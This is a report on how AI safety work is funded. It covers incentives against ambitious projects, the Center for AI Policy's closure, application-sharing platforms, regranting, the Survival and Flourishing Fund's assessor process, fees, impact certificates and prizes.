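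In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun thinks that job and funding incentives discourage safety researchers from choosing ambitious problems, and he praises people who took such risks and failed. In a reply, Buck was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its ambitious theory. But he thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people working on it could have done something better, and that its appearance of ambition had made the research worse. Funding more ambitious work is therefore not an improvement by itself, because funders still have to judge which ambitions are sensible.

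Founders may be cautious even when their funder welcomes risk. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of achieving something worth 1, and an ambitious one has a 5% chance of achieving something worth 40. The ambitious project is worth 2 on average and the safe one 0.8. A funder who backs 20 such ambitious projects, all independent, has a 64% chance of at least one success. But each founder has a 95% chance of failing, and may then struggle to get another grant. Funders can reduce founders' fear of failure by promising to judge renewals on whether the group tested its idea well.

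Other founders say that grants are too small for the work, as Mehta said of Coordinal's funding, or that funders keep young groups from growing. Both complaints are less true of Coefficient Giving than they used to be. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026, and its staff now encourage some groups to ask for more. For example, they recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double the support of the previous four years. Coefficient Giving still expects to refuse many good proposals to concentrate on the ones it thinks most important.

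Founders of small projects have a different set of funders. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million. The average grant was about $7,200, which is enough to try something for a few weeks. A founder whose trial succeeds then has to persuade a larger funder before the money runs out.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington group that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money, because its traditional donors had declined to keep funding it. He argued that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center had shut down for lack of funding.

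In two years the Center's staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. The Center publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. These are respectable results for a small group, but they mostly show what the Center did rather than what effect it had. Even a former employee who defended its work admitted they didn't really know what difference it had made.

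The Center's supporters blamed funders for setting too high a standard for advocacy. They estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding, and that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. They also pointed out that large funders employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, and might favour work their staff understood. Tax law also makes advocacy harder to fund. Gifts to a group that mainly lobbies aren't deductible in the US, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to one.

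Funders had reasons to be cautious about advocacy. Bad advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law, whereas bad research usually wastes money. Some funders also worried that a weak group would use up the limited time officials had for the subject. Supporters replied that AI was entering politics anyway, and that an aide who attends one good briefing may be more willing to attend another. Good briefings do seem likely to increase interest in the subject, but that doesn't address the worry about a group that makes a bad impression.

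The Center had also made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. People who knew the funding world told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Funders didn't all make the same decision, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center several times.

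The closure therefore doesn't show whether the Center was doing good work, because the congressional aides who used that work had no part in the decision to stop funding it. A funder could have asked 20 of the aides, in confidence, what they had done differently after a meeting. Before closing, the staff put together internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

### Asking more people

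The obvious remedy is to have several funders, but applying to each one takes time. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that every group has to pitch separately to every funder. Ten applications at 40 hours each would take a founder ten weeks of full-time work. Grantmaking.ai's solution is a public database where funders can read the same application and see what reviewers thought of it.

Its first round, which closed in July 2026, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. If each applicant spent five hours on a proposal, the 548 who got nothing spent about 2,700 hours in total. The round showed that a small fund could attract many proposals and pay out quickly. Applicants will save much time only if larger funders use the same applications. Lightcone Commons has begun doing this by importing applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund.

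More donors don't necessarily mean more independent opinions. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of AI safety funders besides Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and some of them have billions to give. If its staff like a project that the foundation has decided not to fund, they can offer it to another funder, but this doesn't help a founder whose argument they found unconvincing.

Regranting spreads funding decisions among several people by giving each a budget from a donor, which they can grant without anyone else's agreement. Manifund's regrantors have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, according to Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025). Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant on average.

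The programme's best-known success is Timaeus. In August 2023 four regrantors gave it $143,000 to get started, and *Regranting in 2026* links this grant to Resolution's $160 million. Richardson acknowledges that other funders gave Timaeus more, but thinks the regrantors sped up its work by months by funding it first. The example shows that regrantors can find a promising group early, but not how well they do on average, because Manifund chose it while raising money for the programme. Richardson also discusses grants that were not such good fits, which is more useful to a donor than a list of successes.

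Regranting is particularly good for unusual projects. If each of 22 regrantors independently had a 10% chance of liking a project, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. But the unilateralist's curse makes regranting a poor way to fund anything that might do serious harm.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several assessors to judge the same applications. Each estimates how much good the first dollars would do at each applicant, then the next dollars, and so on. They discuss and revise their estimates, and the donors decide how much influence to give each assessor. A program then lets the assessors take turns allocating money, each to the applicant where they think it would do the most good.

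Taking turns gives a different result from averaging scores. Suppose three assessors control $1 million each. They score project A 9, 0 and 0, and project B 4, 4 and 4. A committee that ranked projects by average score would put the whole $3 million into B first. If the assessors take turns, the first can give $1 million to A, and the other two can give their $2 million to B.

In 2026, twelve assessors worked on the main round, and the Fund recommended $63 million for 115 grants, far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had predicted. But the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some assessors, and that some applications the assessors recommended had not gone forward. Three days after announcing the results, the Fund withdrew one recommendation because of the applicant's public statements. Even with many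 assessors, the organisers and donors still made the final decision. A founder whose grant has been recommended shouldn't hire anyone until the money arrives.

The Fund also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 grants that might do more harm than good, but gave them no veto.

To help groups that can't wait for a round, the Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications it evaluated had received one of these faster grants. Lightcone Commons uses a similar process with shorter applications and hopes to hold a round every month, which could cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. Its first round is expected to give about $45 million, less than Coefficient Giving committed in an average month of 2026. A group of assessors can distribute large sums this way, but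 these rounds don't show that they choose better projects than one good grantmaker would.

### Fees and payment after results

Some nonprofits can rely less on grants by charging users. If a training group covers 20% of its costs with fees, a reserve that would have lasted 12 months lasts 15. Lightcone Commons charges a 5% fee on top of grants, which would bring in about $2.25 million on $45 million in grants if every donor paid the full rate.

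Impact certificates let a nonprofit raise money before its work succeeds and let a funder pay afterwards. The founder sells investors a claim on any later reward. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of producing something a funder would pay $300,000 for. An investor who pays the $50,000 would get back $60,000 on average. At a 15% chance, the average return would be only $45,000, and a sensible investor would refuse. An investor who is too optimistic loses money, and the funder can judge finished work instead of a plan.

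The funder still has to reward a proxy, such as a lab adopting a new test. Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects, because their price can't fall below zero. Suppose the same project also had a 20% chance of doing $500,000 of harm. On average it would do $40,000 more harm than good, but investors would still expect to make a profit.

Longterm Wiki describes Manifund's market in impact certificates as experimental. Other funders have tried paying for finished work without involving investors. By the end of September 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and given $132,000 in advance to eight of more than 100 applicants. The prizes show that a funder can find finished work worth rewarding, but they mostly help researchers who could already afford to do the work.

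The Survival and Flourishing Fund is now trying a much larger prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections in which frontier labs check one another's security under independent supervision. Preparing an inspection costs money long before anyone can win the prize, so the Fund will also consider ordinary grants for that work.
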